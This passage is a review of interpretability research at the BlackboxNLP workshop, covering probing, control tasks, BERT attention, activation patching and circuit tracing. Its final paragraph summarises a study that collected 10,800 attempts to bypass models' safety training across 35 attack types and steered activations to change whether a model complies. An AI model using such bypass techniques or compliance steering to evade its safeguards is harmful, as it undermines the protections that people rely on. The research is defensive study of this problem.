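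ACL said in its call for papers that the theme was "distinct from" the interpretability and analysis track and that theme papers should focus on a model's internal workings. The distinction is hard to see in the suggested topics. One was looking for directions or "knobs" in a model's activations that control its behaviour, for example whether it declines to answer an unanswerable question. But others were measuring the faithfulness of an explanation and finding faults in training data, and the standing track already has keywords for both.

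Authors submitted 124 papers to the theme. The chairs accepted 29 (23.4%) to the main conference and 27 (21.8%) to Findings, compared with averages of 18.9% and 17.8%. Theme papers had also done better than average at ACL 2020, 2021 and 2023, when the themes were different. The theme received only about 1% of the conference's submissions. Many researchers who work on explanations probably stayed with the standing track.

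As part of the theme, the chairs also organised a panel on explainability, and Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist at Princeton University, gave a keynote on why people look for explanations and what makes some satisfying.

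## What the early papers studied: probing, attention and grammar tests

### The four themes of 2018

In their report on the first workshop, Alishahi and colleagues identified four dominant themes. In one, researchers changed a network's input and measured the effect on its performance. For example, Søgaard and colleagues tested parsers, which work out a sentence's grammatical structure, on text without punctuation. Neural parsers were more sensitive to the change than the older parsers they had replaced.

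Other researchers tried to decode knowledge from a network's activations, usually with probes. Raganato and Tiedemann did this with a transformer trained to translate and found that information about meaning was easier to decode from its higher layers.

Some groups redesigned the network so that people could follow how it worked. Hao and colleagues attached a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed, because a researcher can watch what the network adds and removes. But an LSTM made little use of the stack, presumably because it already has its own memory. Alishahi and colleagues concluded that adding a readable part is not enough if the network can bypass it.

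The remaining theme was simplified or formal languages, where the researcher controls every rule. Sennhauser and Berwick trained networks on strings of brackets in which each opening bracket needs a matching closing one. The networks handled short strings but did poorly on strings longer than those in their training data, which suggests that they had learned an approximation of the rule.

### Grammar tests

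Many of the early papers tested grammar with minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in one small respect and only one is grammatical. In one such pair, "The keys to the cabinet" is followed by "are" in one sentence and "is" in the other.

At the first workshop, researchers extended such tests beyond subject-verb agreement. Jumelet and Hupkes studied words like "any", which is fine in "I did not eat any cookies" but odd in "I ate any cookies". Their model detected where these words are allowed, but became less reliable as they got further from the word that allows them. Wilcox and colleagues used sentences such as "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", where "devoured" has no object after it because "what" fills that role. Two language models showed significant sensitivity to such gaps.

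Other researchers ran the agreement test in languages besides English. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) found that networks trained on Basque did substantially worse than networks in earlier English studies, which may mean that popular designs suit English better than some other languages. The paper also used probes, which could often recover the information needed for the right word ending even when the network had predicted the wrong one.

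Transformers did not put an end to agreement errors. Jumelet (2020), in *diagNNose*, a paper on a software library for such analyses, compared an LSTM with three transformers: BERT, its variant RoBERTa, and DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model trained to imitate RoBERTa. With only adverbs between subject and verb, all four scored at least 98.7%. Nouns and names in between caused more trouble:

| Type of sentence | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilRoBERTa | LSTM |
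|---|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete beside the tables approves | 93.3% | 84.7% | 91.1% | 87.2% |
| The athletes beside the table approve | 96.7% | 90.6% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| The women near John remember | 88.4% | 65.9% | 32.4% | 68.9% |

DistilRoBERTa scored below chance on the last type. Jumelet used saliency scores to examine one of its errors, on a sentence beginning "The athletes above Barbara". The word "athletes" pushed the model towards "approve", but too weakly to outweigh the other words.

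Agreement tests remain in use. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) applies them to a family of small models called PolyPythia.

### How an LSTM stores the number of a subject

In *Under the Hood*, the workshop's best paper of 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues investigated where an LSTM stores the subject's grammatical number and where that information is lost.

Two of its co-authors, Dieuwke Hupkes and Willem Zuidema, had helped to develop the method in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017). They had trained small networks to work out sums with brackets and wanted to know what strategy the networks used. Plotting single units was suggestive but inconclusive. So they guessed a strategy, worked out what values a variable would have after each word if the guess was right, and trained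 a classifier to predict those values from the activations. They counted high accuracy as evidence for the guess. They called this tool a diagnostic classifier, but most researchers now call it a probe.

For *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli and colleagues used an existing language model, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units trained on Wikipedia. At each word t, an LSTM updates its activations as follows:

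c(t) = f(t) ∘ c(t−1) + i(t) ∘ c̃(t)

h(t) = o(t) ∘ tanh(c(t))

Here c is the memory cell, which carries information from word to word, c̃ is the new content that could be written to it, and h is the hidden activation the LSTM passes on. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much the network keeps, writes and outputs, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

The researchers trained a separate probe on each of these five components (c, h and the three gates) in each layer, ten probes in all. The training data came from 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. Each probe was trained to predict whether the main verb, and therefore the subject, was singular or plural. A linear probe computes P(plural | a) = σ(θ·a + b), where a is the list of activations in one component at one word.

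They then compared sentences in which the LSTM gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one with sentences in which it did the reverse. Averaged over all words, the probe on the second layer's memory cell was 91% accurate for the first group and 65% for the second. In the first layer, the figures were 76% and 58%. Guessing would give 50%. The probes were most accurate at the subject and the verb, or just after them.

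To test whether the LSTM stored number in the same way throughout a sentence, they borrowed a method from neuroscience. They trained a probe at each position from the subject to the verb and tested it at all the others. Probes trained on the words in between worked well on each other's positions, but probes trained at the subject or the verb did not work well elsewhere. The LSTM evidently stored number in one form around the subject and in another, more stable form over the words between the subject and the verb.

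The same comparison showed that errors begin before the attractor, which came three words after the subject in these sentences. When the LSTM went on to get a sentence wrong, probe accuracy was already lower at the subject and the next word, and it fell below chance after the attractor.

The last experiment tested whether the LSTM used the information that the probes had found. The researchers stopped the network just after the subject, ran the probes on the memory cells and hidden activations of both layers, and measured the probes' error against the correct answer. They then moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced this error:

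a ← a − η ∂E/∂a, with η = 0.5

For a linear probe with the usual measure of error, the step works out as

a ← a + η(y − p)θ

where y is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and p is the probe's probability for "plural". If the subject is plural and the probe gives 0.6, the activations move by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 times θ. If the probe is already almost certain, they hardly move at all. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

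| Test sentences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense versions | 70.7% | 75.6% |

In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the LSTM slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests" before the step and clearly preferred "suggests" after it. Its predictions for the words in between barely changed. The effect lasted until the verb and also affected the gates, which the researchers had not modified.

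The improvement is smaller than the percentages make it look, because the model went from 32 to 35 correct on only 41 original sentences. The nonsense versions, made by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type, are better evidence, with the number correct rising from 261 to 279 out of 369. The researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction of each step, so the method could not repair a model in practice, but it does show that the LSTM's choice of verb depends on the activations given to the probes. The researchers also checked for side effects on a small corpus and found no strong differences, but they gave no overall figure, and Belinkov and Glass criticised a similar omission.

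Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues later studied the same LSTM in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the agreement tests. Two units had especially large effects. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Unit 988 stores the number of singular subjects. Its input gate opens at the subject and then nearly closes, which protects the stored number from later nouns. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

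Lakretz and colleagues could also read number from the rest of the network, but there it was the number of the most recent noun. This is probably why the probes in *Under the Hood* fell below chance after an attractor, as they would have been picking up the attractor's number.

Models do not necessarily use everything a probe can find. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) contrasts *Under the Hood* with work by Elazar and colleagues, who deleted properties such as part of speech from a model's activations. Removing a property that probes could read easily did not always do much harm. By then, some workshop papers had also begun to use activation patching.

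### What BERT's attention heads track

One of the best-known early results came from an analysis of attention presented at the 2019 workshop. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied all 144 attention heads in a version of BERT with 12 layers of 12 heads. They treated each head as a classifier that needed no training. For each word, the head's prediction was the other word that received the most attention. They compared these predictions with grammatical relations that linguists had marked in Wall Street Journal articles.

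For each relation, the baseline in the table below picks the word at whichever fixed distance works best, such as the next word. The first number in a head's name is the layer.

| Relation | Best head | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun ("the" to "keys") | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb ("was" to "lost") | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
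| Possessive to its noun ("her" to "keys") | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition to its object ("to" to "cabinet") | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject to its verb | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Nobody had taught BERT these relations, so the results for determiners and direct objects are striking. The result for subjects is much weaker. It also measures attention from the subject to the verb, but choosing between "is" and "are" requires information to travel from the subject to the verb's position. Each row gives the best of 144 heads, so the table shows only how closely BERT's attention matches grammar at best.

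Another head, 5-4, linked expressions that refer to the same person or thing, such as "the doctor" and a later "she". It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest mention and 69% for a simple system of hand-written rules.

Much of the attention was unrelated to grammar. In layers 6 to 10, over half of it went to a marker that separates passages in BERT's input. Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to this marker when its function does not apply, such as when head 8-10 processes a word that is not a noun. To test this, they measured how much changing the attention to the marker would change BERT's output. From the fifth layer on, the effect was very small.

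No single head captured grammar as a whole, so they also trained a probe on all the heads together. It gives the probability that word i is the word on which word j depends as

P(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ [ wₖ αₖ(i→j) + uₖ αₖ(j→i) ] )

where αₖ(i→j) is the attention that head k pays from word i to word j, and the weights w and u are all the probe learns. This probe linked 61% of words correctly. With ready-made word vectors added, so that the weights could vary with the words, it reached 77%. The same probe scored only 30% on a BERT with random attention weights, and a small network given the word vectors and distances but no attention scored 58%. The trained attention weights therefore contained a good deal of grammatical information.

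Jain and Wallace had questioned whether attention explains a model's predictions, showing that one can often change attention weights substantially without changing the output. Clark and colleagues replied that they were asking what BERT had learned, and that a head that tracks direct objects is an important finding even if BERT does not always use it. The defence is reasonable, but it limits their claim to what the model encodes, as with a probe.

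### Untrained networks and the criticism of probing

At the first workshop, Zhang and Bowman (2018) presented *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, which compared how much grammar networks learn from different kinds of training. They trained LSTMs on four tasks, including language modelling and translation, and probed them for parts of speech. Language models did best. A probe on one trained on a million sentences reached 96.4% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for a translation model trained on five million.

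For comparison, they also probed LSTMs with random weights. The last column of this table shows the accuracy from giving each word its most common tag.

| Data used to train the probe | Best language model | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Most common tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 50,000 sentences) | 97.0% | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |

With all the data available to the probe, training the language model seemed to improve tagging by only about three percentage points. An untrained network has learned no grammar, so the probe must have learned to tag words by itself. Zhang and Bowman suspected that it had memorised the tags that went with combinations of neighbouring words, which even an untrained LSTM records. With 1% of the data, the probe had too little to memorise, and the untrained network fell far behind the trained one.

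They tested the idea by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activations. Probes did better on untrained LSTMs than on any trained one, so the trained networks' higher tagging scores cannot come from a better record of which words are nearby.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "keys" might be tagged as a verb wherever it appears. They then trained the same kind of probe on these tags. No rule of grammar links the words to their tags, so the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

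selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried this on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones:

97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, a popular design at the time, was slightly more accurate on the real tags but almost as good on the random ones:

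97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The larger probe is more accurate, but it can learn nearly any set of tags, so we can infer little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not help. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. The Basque study used probes with two hidden layers, of 100 and 50 units, so memorisation may also have contributed to its results.

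Selectivity can also change the conclusions researchers draw about a model. Linear probes were 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM, so the second layer seemed barely better than random weights. But the second layer's selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained LSTM. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the second layer had less access to each word's identity and had to rely more on what ELMo had learned about grammar.

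Simple probes may also fail to extract some of the information about sentence structure that is present. When the task was to find which word each word depends on, a larger probe was 92.3% accurate, while the simplest managed 89.0%. But the larger probe scored 93.0% on the control task, which gave it a selectivity of −0.7, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage came from ELMo.

Researchers disagreed about whether probes should be simple. According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues argued that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang had asked a different question, closer to how easily one can extract that information. Voita and Titov combined the two concerns by measuring how short a message could convey the tags to someone who already had the activations. Under this measure, a probe that needs a long list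 of memorised cases scores badly even if it is accurate.

Control tasks also have limits. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to design one for a property of a whole sentence. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the measure's underlying assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. If the activations make words easy to identify, they account for some of that success.

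Even a highly selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' activations.

Researchers still use Hewitt and Liang's check. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses random tags in much the same way, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, presents selectivity as a standard safeguard. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the check to models that reason in steps by tying random labels to positions in the reasoning instead of to words. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many of the objections to probes also apply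 to sparse autoencoders, including the lack of evidence that the model uses the features the autoencoders find.

### What the organisers found missing in 2018

Control tasks came a few months after Alishahi and colleagues named evaluation as a major challenge for the field. The first workshop had produced many ways to analyse a network, but researchers had not agreed on how to tell whether an analysis was right. Several papers relied on examples that looked convincing and matched what researchers already believed. The organisers accepted this as a first step but wanted more rigorous measurements, partly so that mainstream NLP would take the work seriously. Belinkov and Glass found the same weakness in research that visualises activations or attention, where few studies had gone beyond examples.

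Some of the 2018 papers asked people to judge explanations. Croce and colleagues built a classifier that justified each decision by pointing to similar training examples, and human annotators rated the justifications. Wallace and colleagues preferred one method of scoring word importance partly because its results agreed better with human perception. The organisers considered this kind of evidence flawed because an explanation can match what a person would consider a good reason even when the model reached its decision in some other way. For example, if a model labels a film review negative because of its length, annotators are still likely to approve of an explanation that wrongly highlights the word "dreadful".

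The organisers also wanted common datasets so that researchers could compare their results. Sentences for testing grammatical agreement were already becoming a standard, but they test what a model can do. Testing a method for explaining models requires cases with known correct explanations. The organisers also hoped that future workshops would have shared tasks.

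## The move towards causal and circuit-style papers

BlackboxNLP turned partly from probing to causal methods after 2022, as its calls for papers and proceedings show. This shift built on experiments that researchers had already presented in 2018 and 2020.

### How the calls for papers changed

The 2022 BlackboxNLP call for papers invited work on saliency, probing and formal languages, among other topics, but did not mention mechanistic interpretability. The 2023 call added it, described as "reverse engineering approaches", and every call since has included it.

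| Topic in the call for papers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding information from activations (probing) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Simplified or formal languages | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluating the methods themselves | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Explaining predictions, for example by saliency | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mechanistic interpretability | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
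| Evaluating steering | no | no | no | no | yes |

Steering means changing a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. The organisers had already listed it in their introduction to the 2025 BlackboxNLP proceedings, so it was not entirely new in 2026.

The organisers changed the wording for probing more than they changed the topic. In the calls for 2023, 2024 and 2026, they described it as testing whether one can decode interpretable information from a model's activations, without using the word "probing".

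The papers themselves are better evidence of the move towards causal work than the five calls, whose topic lists show what organisers hope to receive. None of the calls lists causal interventions by name, and "mechanistic" is ambiguous. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish a narrow technical sense, which requires a causal claim, from a broad one that covers any study of a model's internals. Probing would count as mechanistic in the broad sense.

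### What the papers studied

The count below was made for this reference from the abstracts of the archival papers in three volumes: Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues (2022), *Proceedings of the Fifth BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks*; Belinkov, Kim and colleagues (2024), *Proceedings of the 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop*; and Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues (2025), *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*.

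Each paper counts once. It goes under interventions and circuits if the researchers changed selected activations, components or weights and measured the effect, or traced a computation through particular components. This holds even if they also used probes or sparse autoencoders, so the sparse features row contains only the remaining autoencoder papers. The probing row includes other ways of reading a model's internals, such as comparing the activations of two models. Behavioural tests rely on inputs and outputs. New architectures, training methods and surveys go under "other".

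| Main method | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions and circuits | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Sparse features | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Probing and other readings of internals | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Attribution, attention and other explanations | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Behavioural tests | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| Other | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 37 | 35 | 32 |

The share of papers on interventions and circuits rose from 5% in 2022 to 29% in 2024 and 38% in 2025. But four of those in 2025 came from that year's shared task, where the organisers had set the subject. Without these four, the 2025 share is 8 of 28, or 29%, the same as in 2024, and behavioural tests become the largest group with nine papers.

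Some papers could reasonably go in another row. One from 2024, on how the speech recogniser Whisper represents syllables, mostly uses probes but also removes attention heads. If every doubtful paper were moved to the other row, the figures for interventions would be roughly 4, 7 and 11, a gentler but still clear rise.

The 37 archival papers also leave out some causal work that researchers presented in 2022. The programme in Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues (2022), *BlackboxNLP Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, includes two of the missing posters, *Faithful, Interpretable Model Explanations via Causal Abstraction* and *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Results in Neural Math Problem Solvers*. Some of the later growth may therefore reflect a change in where people published.

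The titles suggest the same shift over a longer period. "Probe" or "probing" appears in 2 of 32 archival titles in 2020, 8 of 37 in 2022, 4 of 29 in 2023, 1 of 35 in 2024 and none of 32 in 2025. The 2023 proceedings (Belinkov, Hao and colleagues, *BlackboxNLP Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*) already include *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems* and *Memory Injections*, which corrected a model's reasoning while it was running.

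Few papers at the first workshop changed a model's activations. None of the first 20 abstracts in Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi (2018), *Proceedings of the 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP*, mentions doing this, although Giulianelli and colleagues did it in *Under the Hood*. Most researchers changed the input or the training data, or looked at activations without altering them. For example, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez examined a model that reads text letter by letter and found a single unit that identified where words ended.

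### Negation and word meaning in BERT

At BlackboxNLP 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts presented *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The children planted an elm" implies "The children planted a tree", but not vice versa. Negating both sentences reverses the direction of the implication, so "The children did not plant a tree" implies "The children did not plant an elm".

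A simple procedure can solve such examples. It checks whether the noun in the first sentence is narrower or broader than the one in the second, then reverses the answer if the sentences contain "not". Models trained on standard inference data failed systematically on the examples with negation. Further training on such examples fixed the problem for BERT. Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether BERT had learned the procedure or just shortcuts that gave the same answers.

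They tested this with interchange interventions, also called activation patching. Suppose the base example has "tree" in the first sentence and "elm" in the second, so the second does not follow from the first. The source example has "poodle" and then "dog", so the second sentence does follow. The researchers copy an activation from BERT's run on the source into its run on the base. If that activation stores the relation between the two nouns, BERT should now predict that the second base sentence follows, as if "tree" were narrower than "elm".

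In general, the test is whether

BERT(base, with a from source) = procedure(base, with r from source)

where a is the activation and r is the relation between the nouns. The equation has to hold whether or not the base contains "not". When it does, the same swap should turn a "yes" into a "no". This makes the test much stricter than checking that a swap changes the output, because the procedure predicts the direction of every change.

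BERT matched the procedure on subsets of the examples, hence "partially" in the title. Geiger and colleagues also trained probes, whose results were consistent with the procedure, and ran two kinds of behavioural test. They used each method to answer a different question about the same model, rather than treating interventions as a replacement for the older methods.

### Learning which neurons to change

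Researchers who want to change neurons must first decide which ones. Lakretz and colleagues switched off the units of an LSTM one at a time. This works well when a single unit matters, but it can miss units that matter only in combination. Testing every combination is impossible because a network with 1,300 units has 2¹³⁰⁰ subsets.

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues found a way round this in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, from the 2022 workshop. They gave each neuron i a switch zᵢ, equal to 1 if the method changes the neuron and 0 if it leaves it alone. In simplified form, they then looked for the switches that minimise

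L(z) + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term, L, is small when the changes shift the model's word probabilities in the desired way, for example from "are" to "is". The second term counts the neurons changed, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Because an on/off switch has no gradient, they let the switches take values in between during the search, so that ordinary training methods could adjust all of them at once. The penalty pushed most of the switches back to zero.

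De Cao and colleagues applied this to subject-verb agreement and gender bias in LSTMs. For each, they found a small set of neurons that controlled the behaviour and had no other discernible role. The search was fast and found better solutions than a trial-and-error method and a gradient-based one. The result fits well with Lakretz and colleagues' discovery of units that specialise in grammatical number, but both studies used LSTMs, so neither shows that transformers have similarly specialised units.

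Ban and colleagues published the only other intervention study among the 2022 archival papers. It examined how models handle the meaning of sentences in which a statement about a group may or may not apply to each member. They used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through a given part of the model, and found that larger models handled the distinction better.

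### Board positions in a model that plays Othello

In 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg gave a workshop talk on *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They studied a transformer that was trained only on lists of moves from Othello games and learned to predict legal next moves. Earlier researchers had found that nonlinear probes could recover the position of the discs from the model's activations. Linear probes did badly, which suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated form.

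Nanda and colleagues showed that the earlier probes had performed poorly because they were trained to predict whether each disc was black or white. The model predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move and which belong to the opponent. Linear probes trained to predict this instead worked very well.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let w be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then

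colour = w × t

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add up the information in the activations but cannot multiply two parts of it. Even if the model stores w and t perfectly, a single linear probe cannot recover colour on every turn. It can recover w.

The probe also gave them a simple way to intervene. For any square, it supplies a direction v that separates "mine" from "the opponent's". They could therefore change the ownership of a disc in the model's activations x by computing

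x' = x + αv

where α sets the size of the change. They then checked whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. They largely did, so the model was using the information that the probe had found. In this study the probe and the intervention were two steps of a single experiment, and it would be odd to call the result a move away from probing.

At the 2024 workshop, Csordás, Potts and colleagues described models that do not store information this way. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat a list of items and found that the smallest ones stored each position in the list at a different order of magnitude instead of in a different direction. They confirmed this by learning the scaling factor for each position and using it to replace individual items. No linear method could separate the items. Larger networks learned linear representations, so the exception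 may matter less for big models, but it shows that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that information is missing.

### Attribution patching

Patching one component at a time takes a lot of compute in a large model. To find a circuit, researchers also want to test the connections between components, which far outnumber the components themselves. Testing 10,000 connections takes about 10,000 patched runs for every pair of sentences.

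In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, from the 2024 workshop, Syed, Rager and Conmy estimated all the effects at once. Take m, the preference for "are" over "is" described earlier, and an activation a that is a_base on the base sentence and a_source on the source. The effect of patching is approximately

m(patched) − m(base) ≈ (a_source − a_base) · ∂m/∂a

The first factor is the change the patch makes to the activation, and the second is the gradient of m. If the patch lowers an activation from 2.0 to 0.5 and the gradient is 1.2, the estimated effect is −1.5 × 1.2 = −1.8, a shift towards "is".

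For a connection between two components, the difference is measured at the output of the earlier component and the gradient at the input of the later one. One run on each of the two sentences gives all the differences and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the method takes three passes however many connections there are. The researchers then rank the connections by estimated effect and delete the least important, leaving a circuit.

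Syed and colleagues compared their rankings with circuits other researchers had already identified. They scored each ranking by the area under a curve that tracks how well the ranking separates connections inside the known circuit from those outside it. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Averaged over the tasks, attribution patching scored higher than the existing methods, including the slower search named in the paper's title. That search tests connections one by one and removes those that make little difference.

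Surprisingly, the approximation beats the more exact method, possibly because the slow search makes a series of yes-or-no decisions in which an early mistake affects later ones, whereas attribution patching scores every connection against the same intact model. The comparison also depends on the accuracy of the known circuits, which may be missing some components.

The approximation is worst when a patch makes a large change. A gradient describes the slope at one point, so if m is flat there but drops steeply further on, the estimate can be close to zero for a very important component. It therefore makes sense to narrow down the candidates with attribution patching and then check the most promising ones with real patches.

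### CausalGym and the main conference

Work of this kind also appeared in the main ACL programme. At ACL 2024, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts presented *CausalGym*, which adapts a collection of grammar tests called SyntaxGym to evaluate interpretability methods. These tests normally check whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence, and CausalGym uses them to measure how well a method can find the part of the model's activations that produces this preference.

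Each method has to propose a direction v of length 1. The researchers then take the activations b from a base sentence and s from a source sentence and swap only what lies along v:

b' = b + ((s − b) · v) v

If v captures grammatical number, this should change the model's preference from "are" to "is" and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. A good direction produces a large change in the output.

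CausalGym applied this to the Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns the direction v by trying to maximise the effect of the swap. Linear probes did less well, as one might expect, since a model may not use everything it encodes. The comparison favours distributed alignment search, because the other methods learn their directions without feedback about the swap. Still, CausalGym made the old complaint about probes measurable, so researchers could compare results across methods and models.

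Arora and colleagues then used the best method to study Pythia-1b at different points in its training. They looked at words such as "any" and at sentences with a gap after the verb, both of which had been studied at the first BlackboxNLP workshop. The model's mechanisms for handling both developed in distinct stages rather than gradually.

### Circuit-Tracer

By 2025 the main obstacle for many researchers was that finding, drawing and checking a circuit required several separate libraries. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues combined these steps in *Circuit-Tracer*, an open-source library they presented at that year's workshop.

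The library finds feature circuits, whose components are sparse features instead of neurons or attention heads. The features come from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to approximate what part of a layer computes. Given a prompt such as "The keys to the cabinet", the library identifies the active features that contributed to the next word and the earlier features that contributed to those, then connects them in a graph from the input words to the output. The user can then remove weak connections, group related features and label them.

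The graph is still only a hypothesis. The transcoders imitate the model imperfectly, and the method treats the attention weights as given, so it cannot explain why a head attended to "keys". The library therefore also lets users intervene on the real model. If a feature in the graph seems to represent a plural subject, they can switch it off and see whether the preference for "are" disappears.

Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters, 200 times as many as the Pythia model in which Marks and colleagues had traced agreement a year earlier. They also connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore features without writing code. A linguist with no experience of patching can now test a hypothesis about a model fairly easily. People will probably also find it easier to produce a convincing graph and skip the checks.

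### What the interventions found

Several studies from 2024 and 2025 show what an intervention can add to a probe. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that models store positive and negative sentiment along a single direction. Deleting that direction from every word of a film review reduced accuracy at classifying sentiment from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Deleting it only at the commas still reduced accuracy to 82%, so the model had evidently collected information about sentiment at punctuation marks.

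Ben Artzy and Schwartz replaced activations to find out when a model stops drawing on earlier words. They gave it the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the activation for "Italy" with one for "France". The model answered "Paris" if they did this in lower layers, but it still answered "Rome" if they did it in the top third, because by then it had moved the information about the country elsewhere. Lasri and colleagues had seen much the same with grammatical number in BERT.

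Interventions can also mislead. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied an attention head in GPT-2 Small that keeps the model from repeating words too readily. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the word's probability. This mechanism explained 76.9% of the head's effect. But if someone switches off the earlier component that promoted the word, the head has nothing to suppress and stops lowering the word's probability. The output then changes less than expected, an effect called self-repair, and that component seems less important than it was. The head's response accounted for 39% of self-repair in one narrow task.

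By 2025 many researchers were using interventions to control models as well as to explain them, with mixed results. Du, Zheng and colleagues manipulated just 50 neurons to change a model's answers to addition problems, and obtained the digit they wanted over 80% of the time in the ones place and nearly 70% in the tens place. Xie, Kim and colleagues were less successful when they altered neurons associated with particular languages to stop models from answering in the wrong language. This reduced the unwanted output by only 0.83% on average. The changes also affected the meaning of the text, and although they made words in the target language more likely, those words were often still not the most likely.

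Many authors in 2025 did not look inside models, and two of their studies could have appeared at the first workshop with only the models changed. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues tested how well language models reason about obligation and permission, and found biases similar to those psychologists have observed in people. Anh, Nouwen and Poesio found that models struggled to recognise ambiguous plural pronouns as ambiguous unless told to look for ambiguity.

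### Why interventions became more common

Doubts about probing gave researchers a reason to intervene on models' internals. In motivating their method, De Cao and colleagues noted that existing methods did not guarantee that a model uses the information they find. But these doubts do not explain when the shift happened, since probing was still the largest group in 2022, after Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) and Belinkov's review of the criticism (2021).

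Many researchers responded to the criticism by adding an intervention to their probes. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues collected 10,800 attempts to bypass models' safety training, using 35 kinds of attack, and trained probes to predict which would succeed. The probes were accurate on attacks like those in their training data but did not transfer well to other kinds. The researchers then used the probes to change the model's activations, and its tendency to comply shifted in the predicted direction. Nonlinear probes produced larger and more reliable effects than linear ones. The table above lists this paper as an intervention study, although its interventions depended on probes.

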